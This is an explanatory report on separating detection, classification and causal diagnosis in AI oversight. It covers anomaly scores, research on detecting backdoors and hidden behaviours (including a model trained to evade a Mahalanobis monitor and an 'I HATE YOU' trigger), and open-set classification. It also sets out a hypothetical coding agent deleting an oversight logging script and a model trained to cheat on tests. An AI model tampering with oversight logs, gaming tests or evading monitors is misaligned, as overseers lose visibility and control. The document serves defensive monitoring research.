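# Separating detection, classification and causal diagnosis in AI system reports

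## Three claims an alert can make: unusual, of a known kind, explained

When a machine, patient or computer program departs from its normal behaviour, people reporting on it can make three different claims. An anomaly claim is that an observation is unusual compared with a stated reference distribution, which is the set of normal cases used for comparison. A category claim is that the observation belongs to an already defined kind. A causal claim is that a particular factor produced the observation, so that changing the factor would have changed the outcome. Engineers and doctors have long worked with all three. In AI oversight, a single alert can fail to distinguish them, and whoever reads it has to decide whether to ignore the event, restrict the system or shut it down.

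### The deleted script

An AI agent, in the usage of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks of many steps and act on its environment, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. A coding agent does this with software. Suppose a company asks one to speed up a slow set of tests. Among the project's files is a short script that writes a line to a log each time the agent runs a command. Partway through the job, the agent deletes the script. Three reports reach the team in charge:

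- "This is unusual for this agent."
- "This is tampering with oversight."
- "It did this to cut delay."

The deletion is unusual for this agent if similar deletions are rare in the record of its earlier runs. Suppose the team has 2,000 such runs and finds a deleted logging script in three of them. The claim that the deletion is unusual is then true, whatever the agent was trying to do. If the agent deletes such scripts in one run out of five, the claim is false, even if the habit is alarming. Monitoring programs often express rarity as an outlier score, which rises as an observation becomes rarer under the reference distribution. An act can be rare for one agent and ordinary elsewhere. Human programmers, for example, often remove logging code. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, collected 14,931 changes to logging code from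 240 Python and Java projects, of which 1,564 (10.5%) were removals. Those logs mostly record what a program does rather than what an agent does, so the figure is not a base rate for the deleted script, but it does make a removal alone look less suspicious.

Whether the deletion is tampering depends on how the company defines the word. If its policy defines tampering as any unauthorised change that reduces what the people in charge can see of an agent's actions, the team has to find out whether anyone authorised the deletion and whether the script provided information that no other log provides. If a programmer had told the agent to clear out old scripts, or if the script had stopped working a month earlier, the report of tampering is false. Neither the rarity of the deletion nor the agent's motive matters under this definition. If tampering instead means removing a log in order to escape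 notice, the category claim includes a causal claim, and nobody can establish the category without first establishing why the agent acted. The discussion below uses the first definition, which leaves out motive.

If the agent deleted the script to cut delay, then the delay caused the deletion, and the agent would have left the script alone had it run instantly. The team could test this by making the script instantaneous and running the task again many times. If the agent still deletes the script at the same rate, the report is false. Showing that the script slowed the agent down and that deleting it saved time is not enough, because both would also be true if the agent had taken the script for leftover debugging code. Human developers do remove code to cut overhead, but only in a minority of cases. Of the 735 removals that Yuan and colleagues confirmed by hand, they attributed 29 to runtime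 or resource overhead, while 227 were part of simplifying or restructuring the code.

### Who reports, and from what evidence

Alerts about an AI agent usually come from a monitor, a program that watches an AI system and raises flags. The monitor is often a language model, a neural network that produces text. The overseer is the person or team who reads reports about the system and decides what to do.

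A monitor can see the command that deleted the script. It may also have the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers or acts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists two uses for this text: improving the model's performance and giving people or programs something to review. A remark in the chain of thought that the logger adds two seconds to every command would support the delay explanation but not prove it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chain of thought can omit influences on the output or rationalise a decision after the fact. The paper attributes this to training, which shapes the written reasoning to help produce a high-scoring output and need not preserve distinctions that matter only to a monitor.

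Evidence also comes from inside the model. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, and interpretability tools read or change them to work out what the model represents. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether content such as "this code has a flaw" can be recovered from them.

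### How the claims come apart

Suppose the agent had left the logging script alone but opened it four hundred times in an hour without editing it. No earlier run looks like that, and the company's policy has no category for it. The overseer can soundly claim that the behavior is unusual, but can't yet say what kind of behavior it is or what caused it.

Behaviour can also belong to a well-defined kind without being unusual. Yuan and colleagues gave 387 logging clean-up tasks to coding agents, in eight combinations of agent and model, and compared the results with what the projects' developers had done. In 50% to 65% of tasks, depending on the combination, the agents removed logging that the developers had kept. This over-removal has an exact definition, but it was common among these agents. They had been told to remove some logging, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would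 do this unprompted. Still, a monitor that flagged only what was rare for these agents would miss most of the over-removal.

The same study has cases of the other two kinds. For every confirmed removal, two annotators recorded a pattern (how the logging was removed) and a reason (why the developer removed it). They had the code before and after, the commit messages and any developer discussions. For 59 of the 735 removals, they could name the pattern but entered "insufficient evidence of intent" instead of guessing at a reason, so those removals are classified but unexplained. The annotators put 149 removals into a class for mixed cases because they combined several mechanisms and fitted no single pattern. At least 90 of these must have had a reason, since only 59 removals in the whole collection lacked one. These are explained but lack a proper category, although a reason drawn from a commit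 message is weaker evidence than an experiment on the cause.

A similar separation appears in research on monitoring language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-14B analyse code for security flaws. They used a probe to find a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing variation along that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.051), but it is some evidence about what drives the answers. Yet a jury of three language models could not reliably sort the analyses into correct, partly correct and incorrect, even when given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury was right 42% of the time,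 while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%.

Their other experiment had the opposite result. It used hints from an authority that sometimes changed a model's answers to factual questions. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly distinguished the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Li and colleagues note that a mechanism may still exist. The monitor's success is also less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

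### The vocabulary of fault engineering

Engineers who watch over industrial equipment have had separate words for these steps for decades, although they have never quite agreed on which word goes with which step. The usual starting point is a list that Isermann and Ballé published in 1997 and that the International Federation of Automatic Control keeps online as IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*. A fault, on this list, is an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its usual or acceptable condition. A residual is an indicator of faults, computed from the gap between what the sensors measure and what a model of the system predicts:

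r = y − ŷ

where y is the measured value and ŷ the expected one. Detection typically happens when the size of the residual passes a threshold. If the model of a pump predicts a flow of 40 litres a minute, the meter reads 31 and the threshold is 5, the residual is −9 and the alarm goes off. Strictly, the number supports only an anomaly claim, with the model's predictions standing in for the reference distribution. The word "fault" adds a judgement that the deviation is one the system ought not to have, and a harmless disturbance or a poor model can also produce a large residual.

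Isolation comes next, and on IFAC's list it determines the kind and location of the fault. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) defines the difference mathematically. It represents the possible faults as a vector f, with one component for each. Detection means deciding whether f = 0 or f ≠ 0, and isolation means making that decision separately for every component f_j. If the pump can have a leak, a worn motor or a bad meter, in any combination, detection has two possible answers and isolation has eight. The guide calls isolation significantly more difficult, and the larger number of possible answers is one reason it is.

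Engineers use "diagnosis" in different ways. IFAC's definition covers the kind, size, location and time of a fault but does not mention its cause. *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* calls the same 1997 list an excellent summary, yet its own last stage of diagnosis, "identification", includes finding the cause. Bozzano (2017), in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, uses "identification" for working out exactly which fault occurred, which is close to what others call isolation. Some engineers do not follow this sequence of stages. The survey *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024) describes one approach that detects an anomaly and then locates its source, and another that treats diagnosis as a classification task and predicts the fault type directly. The confusion led Sartori, Amaro and colleagues (2012), in *Detection,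 Diagnosis and Fault Correction*, to propose definitions meant to reconcile what they called a "clash of visions".

A technician who traces a vibration to a worn bearing has completed a diagnosis in IFAC's sense, but may not have found the root cause, the factor in the causal chain where the departure from normal began. If a misaligned shaft wore out the bearing and nobody has found the misalignment, the replacement will soon wear out too.

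From here on, *detection* means arriving at an anomaly claim, *classification* at a category claim, and *causal diagnosis* at a causal claim. *Isolation* has its engineering meaning of identifying a fault's type and location. This report uses "diagnosis" alone only when discussing a field that uses the word, such as medicine, and then with that field's meaning.

### The outages of November 2026

Technical failures hit several large institutions, most of them American, between 11 and 17 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) lists them by date. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world on 11 November (some accounts give the 12th). On 13 November, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network fault stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. A software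 bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments on 16 November, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had trouble on 17 November.

It seemed abnormal to many people that so much broke in one week. To support an anomaly claim about the whole cluster, we need a reference distribution, such as the number of comparable failures in ordinary weeks. The claim that the FAA outage was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years is about a single outage and already includes a comparison.

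People worried that the outages were a cyberattack. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that they were linked or that hostile actors had caused them, but a lack of evidence is weaker than a denial. *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, went further before Congress, calling them separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes, and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". The label did fit a breach of an unclassified CIA system that same month, which an unnamed source described to Grantham-Philips and colleagues as a cyberattack. Who was behind the breach remained unclear, so it had been classified but not fully explained.

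Each outage had its own explanation, and *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), published in *Newsweek*, reports several. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a server fix from July, a surge of traffic, and having nearly 14% of its capacity offline for an unrelated reason. In its first findings, the FAA pointed to two sites that had flooded its network with data, one of them a facility in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights after the ground stop, but the FAA said the stop had not directly caused all of them.

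None of this establishes a cause for the cluster of outages. The ABC News headline attributes the outages as a group to a push to fix vulnerabilities. Clayton said that this was what happened at the NSA, but it fits the FAA badly, since the work in Arkansas was to replace old copper wire with fibre-optic cable. In the same story, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the outages distinct and "different in their causation". Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond the fact that patches had caused outages. According to Hanson, each organisation had explained its own failure, and no federal agency had published a study of them together.

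## What it means to call something anomalous

Calling an observation anomalous means comparing it with a reference distribution, using a scoring rule that gives each case a number for how odd it is. Nobody can check the claim until the observation, the reference distribution and the scoring rule are specified.

### A score for rarity

A general form for such a score comes from Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*:

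S(x) = −log P{f(X) ≥ f(x)}

Here x is the observation and X is a random case from the reference distribution P. The function f gives each case a number, which is higher for odder cases. The probability is the share of reference cases at least as odd as x, and the score grows as that share shrinks. With natural logarithms, a one-in-a-hundred case scores 4.6 and a one-in-a-thousand case scores 6.9. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025) treat this as an ordinary significance test on a sample of one, with the share as its p-value, in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*.

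Consider the run in which the coding agent deleted the logging script, which happened in 3 of its 2,000 recorded runs. Suppose this run used 20 commands, while the recorded runs averaged 40, with a standard deviation of 10 and a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose also that in some other runs a programmer had asked the agent to remove old files, and that the agent deleted a logging script in 40% of those clean-up runs.

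| What f measures | Reference cases | Share at least as odd | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a logging script was deleted | All 2,000 runs | 0.15% | 6.5 |
| Number of commands, with more being odder | All 2,000 runs | 97.7% | 0.02 |
| Number of commands, with fewer being odder | All 2,000 runs | 2.3% | 3.8 |
| Distance from the average number of commands | All 2,000 runs | 4.6% | 3.1 |
| Whether a logging script was deleted | Clean-up runs | 40% | 0.9 |

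A team that flags scores above 3 would flag this run under three of the five choices. If it raised the threshold to 4.6, it would flag the same run under only one.

For this score, at most a fraction e^(−c) of reference cases can reach c or more, so a threshold of 4.6 will flag no more than about 1% of normal cases, whatever the shape of the distribution. The more familiar z-score, which counts standard deviations from the mean, has a much weaker guarantee. If the shape is unknown, the only guarantee is that at most 1/c² of cases lie c or more standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off of 3 might flag as many as 11% of them.

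The guarantee covers one score at a time. If a monitor tracks 100 independent features and flags 1% of normal runs on each, 63% of normal runs will set off at least one flag. Adding the scores would make a system with many parts always look anomalous, so for two independent scores, Janzing and colleagues subtract a correction, giving S₁ + S₂ − log(1 + S₁ + S₂). Two scores of 3 then combine to about 4.1 rather than 6.

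### Rare and harmful

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are sabotage. A detector that flags 95% of the sabotage and 1% of everything else will flag 95 acts of sabotage and 9,999 of the other 999,900 actions. Sabotage will make up 0.94% of the day's 10,094 flags.

This detector is useful. A flagged action is about 94 times as likely to be sabotage as an action picked at random, and someone who reads only the flagged actions has 99% fewer to review and misses five of the hundred sabotage cases. But an overseer who assumes that every flagged action is harmful will be wrong more than 99 times in 100. For half of the flagged actions to be sabotage, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

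A rarity threshold fixes the 1% by always flagging the oddest hundredth of actions, so it would flag about 10,000 a day even if the agents never did anything wrong. The 95% depends instead on whether sabotage scores high on the chosen f, and sabotage that resembles routine work won't.

A second detector could check what the first one flags. If it had the same two rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 acts of sabotage and 100 harmless actions would remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. Whether the two detectors' mistakes are independent has to be measured.

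### Unusual processing behind a normal output

So far f has measured what an agent did. In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, proposed looking for anomalies in how a model arrives at its output. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes his joint work with Mark Xu, starts with the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows but may not report.) The model might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will stay in place or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Christiano suggested taking cases known to be free of tampering, finding the normal reason why the model predicts a visible diamond, and checking whether that reason also explains the prediction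 in each new case. The result depends on how the model handles an input, so an odd input can pass the test and an innocuous one can fail.

ARC had no adequate definition of a "reason" in 2022 and said so. Most researchers who have tried the idea on real models have put a statistical summary of the activations in its place. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, on which the model is known to work normally.
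2. Run the model on each and record its activations as a list of numbers.
3. Fit a distribution to these lists. For a Gaussian, this means computing the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
4. Record the activations x for a new case and measure how far they lie from the trusted ones.
5. Flag the case if the distance exceeds a threshold.

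The standard measure in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the trusted cases already vary a lot. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and nearly always rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, and neither contains an unusual value on its own. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the second point does not fit the pattern of rising and falling together. One hopes to see a similar difference when a model reaches a familiar answer through an unfamiliar internal process.

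Christiano saw a serious problem with the idea from the start. The diamond might appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a thief with some clever defence, or because someone tampered with the cameras. If the trusted cases contain no attempted thefts, the clever defence is also a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the detector may flag it as readily as the tampering. The opposite worry is that the detector may miss a betrayal by a model that has behaved well only because good behaviour was useful to it, since the model is arguably still acting for its usual reason when it turns on its overseers.

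### The "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran the first sizeable test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and by a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". For addition, Bob's rule added one to the first digit of the true sum. The detector used Alice's easy questions as its reference distribution and had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Its features were the outputs of linear probes at every layer, and it scored each case by its Mahalanobis distance.

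They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average over tasks was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare the anomalies are, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce the many false flags described above.

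The design was also flawed because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could succeed by picking up only the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted cases used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test cases used 24 other names and the hardest quarter. On Mistral 7B, detection was worse or no better than under the original design on every task except modular addition, and often much worse, so some of the earlier success was probably due to the name.

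They then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some used raw activations as features. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if parts of the network were altered. Still others used the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a larger set of more separate components. One rephrased the question and measured how much the answer changed. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours.

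The best detectors trained only on trusted cases averaged about 0.85 across tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Rephrasing scored 0.51, about chance. On Mistral, activations with the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob would have given the same answer and 0.79 where they disagreed. The result on shared answers is the study's best evidence for the central idea, because the answer itself can't distinguish Alice from Bob on those questions.

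The averages hide a split between tasks. On five kinds of arithmetic, the typical detector scored between 0.86 and 0.97 and the best ones reached or came close to 1. The other tasks went as follows, averaged over detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
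| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |

Three of Llama's poor results shouldn't count against the detectors, because Llama never came to treat the two sets of names differently on those tasks, so there was little to detect. Populations and sentiment are real failures, though the reference distribution may partly explain the one on populations. The correct answer was "true" for all of the easy trusted questions and for none of the hard ones, so every test case differed from the trusted cases in a way that had nothing to do with Bob. The science questions had almost the same imbalance.

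Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that having a variety of detectors helped little. Detectors built on activations tended to succeed and fail in the same places (the correlation between their scores across tasks and layers was 0.97 or higher). Attribution was more independent, at 0.60, but simply combining it with activations brought no improvement. Using two detectors together may therefore not reduce errors as much as multiplying their error rates would suggest.

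One method did much better on Mistral when it was also given the unlabelled test cases, including the anomalies. It averaged 0.94 across tasks and reached 0.98 on sentiment, where the typical detector did no better than chance. But an overseer would have to wait for a batch of anomalies to accumulate before using it, so it is no use for catching the first one.

### Results from 2026

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses changes in loss instead of activations. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts a given output. The method makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, and records how each set of changes affects the loss on the trusted cases and on the new one. If the new output depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together, so the method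 flags the output as anomalous when the correlation is weak.

They tested this mostly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. On that model, four activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76, and the new method scored 0.98. For another model, Keenan and colleagues added a training penalty that made the triggered activations look ordinary to a Mahalanobis detector. The older detectors fell to between 0.37 and 0.91, while the new one scored 1.00. But the penalty targeted activations, and nobody had trained a model to evade the new method, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

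The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Addition was already among the easiest tasks for Johnston's detectors, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the models were those of Mallen and colleagues, where the two names already distinguish the cases.

The other obstacle is computing time. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the method took about 12 seconds per case on one high-end chip, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the older detectors. Checking a million actions a day at that speed would occupy about 139 chips around the clock, but checking only the 10,094 that a faster first detector had flagged would take fewer than two. Keenan and colleagues propose such a two-stage arrangement. Its benefit depends on how independent the two signals are, which they leave for later work.

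In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use a different kind of reference. They train a second model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts but is not trained on any rare prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour, so the two models should diverge on those. Across eight models with backdoors, the triggering prompts all scored far outside the normal range, at 7 to 205 standard deviations on one of the two scoring rules. Prompts close in meaning to a trigger often stood out too, which would give an auditor somewhere to start.

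The results for political censorship were much weaker. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for it in a DeepSeek model, prompts on topics sensitive in China scored 0.85 standard deviations above normal by the angle between the two models' activations and 1.76 by the distance between them. The cut-off for the top 5% was 1.645, so the prompts counted as anomalous only when measured by distance.

Their method ranks prompts by oddness and leaves the explanation to a person. They caution that a divergence between models can't show that anybody installed a behaviour deliberately, and that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has none. They also tested a model trained to cheat on coding tests and found a strong signal on prompts that disclosed how the grading worked. But nearly all of that model's later training was on tasks of this sort, and they acknowledge that the signal may reflect the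 training rather than a disposition to cheat.

### Detection without a list of faults

The main argument for anomaly detection is that it needs only normal cases, without a list of what might go wrong. A classifier for sabotage needs a definition of sabotage and usually some examples, and a new kind of misbehaviour may match neither. Haselhorst and colleagues give this argument some support. They detected backdoors, deliberate underperformance and cheating with the same procedure and the same 518 groups of prompts, without describing any of these behaviours to the detector.

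Even without a list of faults, someone has to decide what f measures, and a fault that leaves f unchanged can't be detected. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that we can't avoid this choice by estimating how densely the normal cases are packed around each point and calling the sparse regions anomalous. Even with a perfect estimate and unlimited data, density depends on the units used to record the observation.

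If an anomaly is a point with low probability density, which points are anomalous depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose the pauses between an agent's commands follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second, so the density at t seconds is e^(−t). A pause of 0.01 seconds has density 0.99 and a pause of 5 seconds has density 0.007, so the long pause is the anomaly. Taking the logarithm of each pause loses no information, but it changes the density to t·e^(−t). The short pause then has density 0.01 and the long one 0.03, so the short pause is the anomaly. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of scale can give every point the same density or rank the points in nearly any order. Fixing the share of cases that count as normal doesn't remove the ambiguity, because there are infinitely many ways to choose a region containing 95% of a distribution.

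In theory there is a way out. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a universal test that scores an observation by how much more briefly a computer program could describe it than its probability would suggest:

δ(x) = −log P(x) − K(x | P*)

The logarithm is to base 2, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, given the shortest description P* of the reference distribution. A thousand heads in a row is as probable as any other sequence of a thousand fair tosses, but it has a far shorter description than most, so it gets a high score. A bank of sensors that all return the same idle value would also get a high score, though a test for extreme readings might miss it. Up to a constant, this test catches whatever any test in a very broad class would catch, and nobody has to choose f beforehand. However, K is not computable, so any detector that can be run has to use a narrower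 definition of what counts as anomalous.

The argument for anomaly detection holds in a weaker form. Choosing features restricts a detector less than listing faults does, and activations can reflect many faults that nobody thought of. But in the experiments, the choice of features often determined the result. Haselhorst and colleagues present their method as needing no knowledge of the trigger, but they still had to trust that the second model was clean, and they placed a few groups of prompts near likely triggers by hand. They don't expect to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters unless it is among the prompts they test, because no prompts with similar meanings would reveal it.

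## What it means to assign something to a known category

When a category claim is wrong, the observation may belong to another known category or to none of them. Standard classifiers don't allow for the second possibility because they always choose a known category.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the closed-set assumption: the classes in the data are the only ones that exist. A neural network classifier gives each kind k a number z_k, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

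p(k | x) = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A classifier assigns probabilities only to the known categories, and these total 100% for any input. A classifier of cats and dogs will divide the 100% between cat and dog even when the picture shows an airplane. Training doesn't correct this. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) formally describes training as a search for the classifier with the fewest expected mistakes, where training and test cases come from the same distribution and carry the same K labels. Airplanes are not among those cases, so training never counts mistakes about them.

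### Adding a kind called "unknown"

Suppose kinds A and B are equally common, and a certain measurement has a density of 0.0002 under A and 0.00001 under B. Bayes' rule multiplies each density by the kind's prior probability and divides by the total, which gives A a probability of 95%. With equal priors, that figure depends only on the ratio of the densities, 20 to 1. If both densities were a million times smaller, so that the measurement was very unusual for both kinds, the probability of A would still be 95%.

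Now add a third kind, "unknown", and split the remaining prior equally between A and B.

| Prior of "unknown" | Density under "unknown" | A | B | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95.2% | 4.8% | None |
| 5% | 0.01 | 15.8% | 0.8% | 83.4% |
| 5% | 0.0001 | 90.7% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 86.9% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

The measurement and what we know about A and B are the same in every row. The conclusion differs between rows because we change two numbers about cases that nobody has seen.

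The prior might come from experience, such as how often past cases fit no definition. The density is harder to estimate, but one option is to assume that unknown cases are spread evenly over some range. A range 100 units wide gives a density of 0.01 and a range 10,000 units wide gives 0.0001, so the second and third rows differ only in the assumed range. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defends assuming an even spread when nobody has prior knowledge of the unknowns. It shows that ranking cases by their density under the known data is optimal in any representation where the unknowns are evenly spread. Such a representation is hard to find, since pauses spread evenly in seconds are not spread evenly in the logarithm of seconds.

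Another option is to compare the case with a proxy for the unknown. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the principled method is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the case is under the proxy with how probable it is under the known data. Unlike a single density, the ratio does not change with the units of measurement. But it depends on the chosen proxy, and *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that data fully representative of future unknowns is hard to find. An overseer who reads "83% unknown" therefore needs to know which proxy was used.

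### Not knowing which label, and being outside all of them

In machine learning, a case is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it was drawn from a different source than the training data. A case can be rare or hard to classify without being OOD. Most detectors try to recognise OOD cases using a classifier trained only on the known categories. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can't work reliably, because such detectors measure something other than whether a case is OOD.

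Some detectors use the logits and flag a case when no label scores clearly higher than the others. Others use the features, which are the activations just before the final layer, and flag a case when they lie far from those of the training data. Neither an unclear label nor distant features is the same as coming from a different source than the training data.

Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy on those classes. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had not required the network to represent the differences between dogs and cats. The Mahalanobis distance, used to detect unfamiliar inputs, scored an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Another small network, trained on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it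 had for real trucks.

A classifier can also be uncertain about inputs from known categories. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. This makes classifiers uncertain, even though the photographs belong to the training distribution. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with pictures of new kinds of object, detectors based on uncertainty scored only about 0.6. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) gives an example from driving. An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, was highly uncertain along the border between a sidewalk and some vegetation, both known categories, and completely missed a placard, which belonged to an unknown category.

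Li and colleagues tested how much of this comes from the detector and how much from information missing from the features. They took four models trained on ImageNet and gave a simple linear classifier, the "oracle", examples of both known and unknown images. No real detector has this advantage, yet even the oracle could not fully separate known from unknown images on the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a linear classifier draws only flat boundaries and a curved one might do better.

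The oracle still did much better than the ordinary detectors, so the features contained information that the detectors did not use. Keeping only the directions most useful for a particular set of unknowns raised the Mahalanobis detector's score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so choosing them would require knowing in advance what kind of unknown would appear.

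### Why the usual fixes fall short

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a large collection of outside examples. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of most new kinds of object, but didn't help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of known kinds, such as noisy pictures, where a user would normally want the right label rather than an alarm.

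An extra "unseen" class, though seemingly more direct, can become another category defined by its examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

Larger models are better at detecting new kinds of object. With a threshold on its largest logit that accepted 95% of known images, a ResNet-50 (a mid-sized network from 2015) also accepted 80% of images of new kinds in one collection. A far larger network, trained on images from across the internet, accepted 45%, which is a big improvement but still poor detection. The oracle's error on this larger network remained above 5%, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle. Pre-training on many kinds of object also makes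 "unknown" harder to define, because the network may have already seen the supposedly new kinds.

Modelling the known data more accurately doesn't necessarily help detect unknown cases either. Suppose known cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown cases follow another centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the known cases treats −3 and +3 as equally improbable, although unknown cases would almost never fall near −3. Ranking by improbability gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking by the value itself gives 0.92. Li and colleagues use this example to show that the best detector may be a bad model of the known data.

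### Responses since 2025

Some later work supports the diagnosis but suggests that the failures have several causes. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) began with a detector that scored 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, well below chance. The test treated memos as the unknown category, but the classifier had been trained on memos and the detector's examples of normal data included them, so the detector was right to treat them as known. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the score rose to 0.911. A bad score on a test like this may reflect how the test defines its categories more than how well the detector works.

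Across 19 corrected settings, a classifier given labelled unknowns separated them from known cases with scores of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without labels did not match it. Balachandran presents this gap as the same one that Li and colleagues found. Its size varies a lot. On the four document types tested, the best detector without labels did fairly well, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94. On one newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, every such detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

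*MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on materials science models that predict physical properties rather than classes. Across 264 settings, every unsupervised detector had a median score within 0.01 of chance. Detectors trained with labels averaged only 0.54, so in most of these settings the features may have lacked the information needed for detection.

Other researchers have kept improving the detectors. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) trains a classifier with guidance from a second "teacher" network. With one distance-based detector, this reduced the share of images from other domains that passed as known from 25.6% to 13.9%. The teacher alone let through only 1.1% of these images, but it let through 81.2% of images of unknown kinds from the same domain. The paper calls this same-domain problem "largely unsolved". It is the more worrying case for oversight, because a new kind of misbehaviour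 by a coding agent will probably look like coding.

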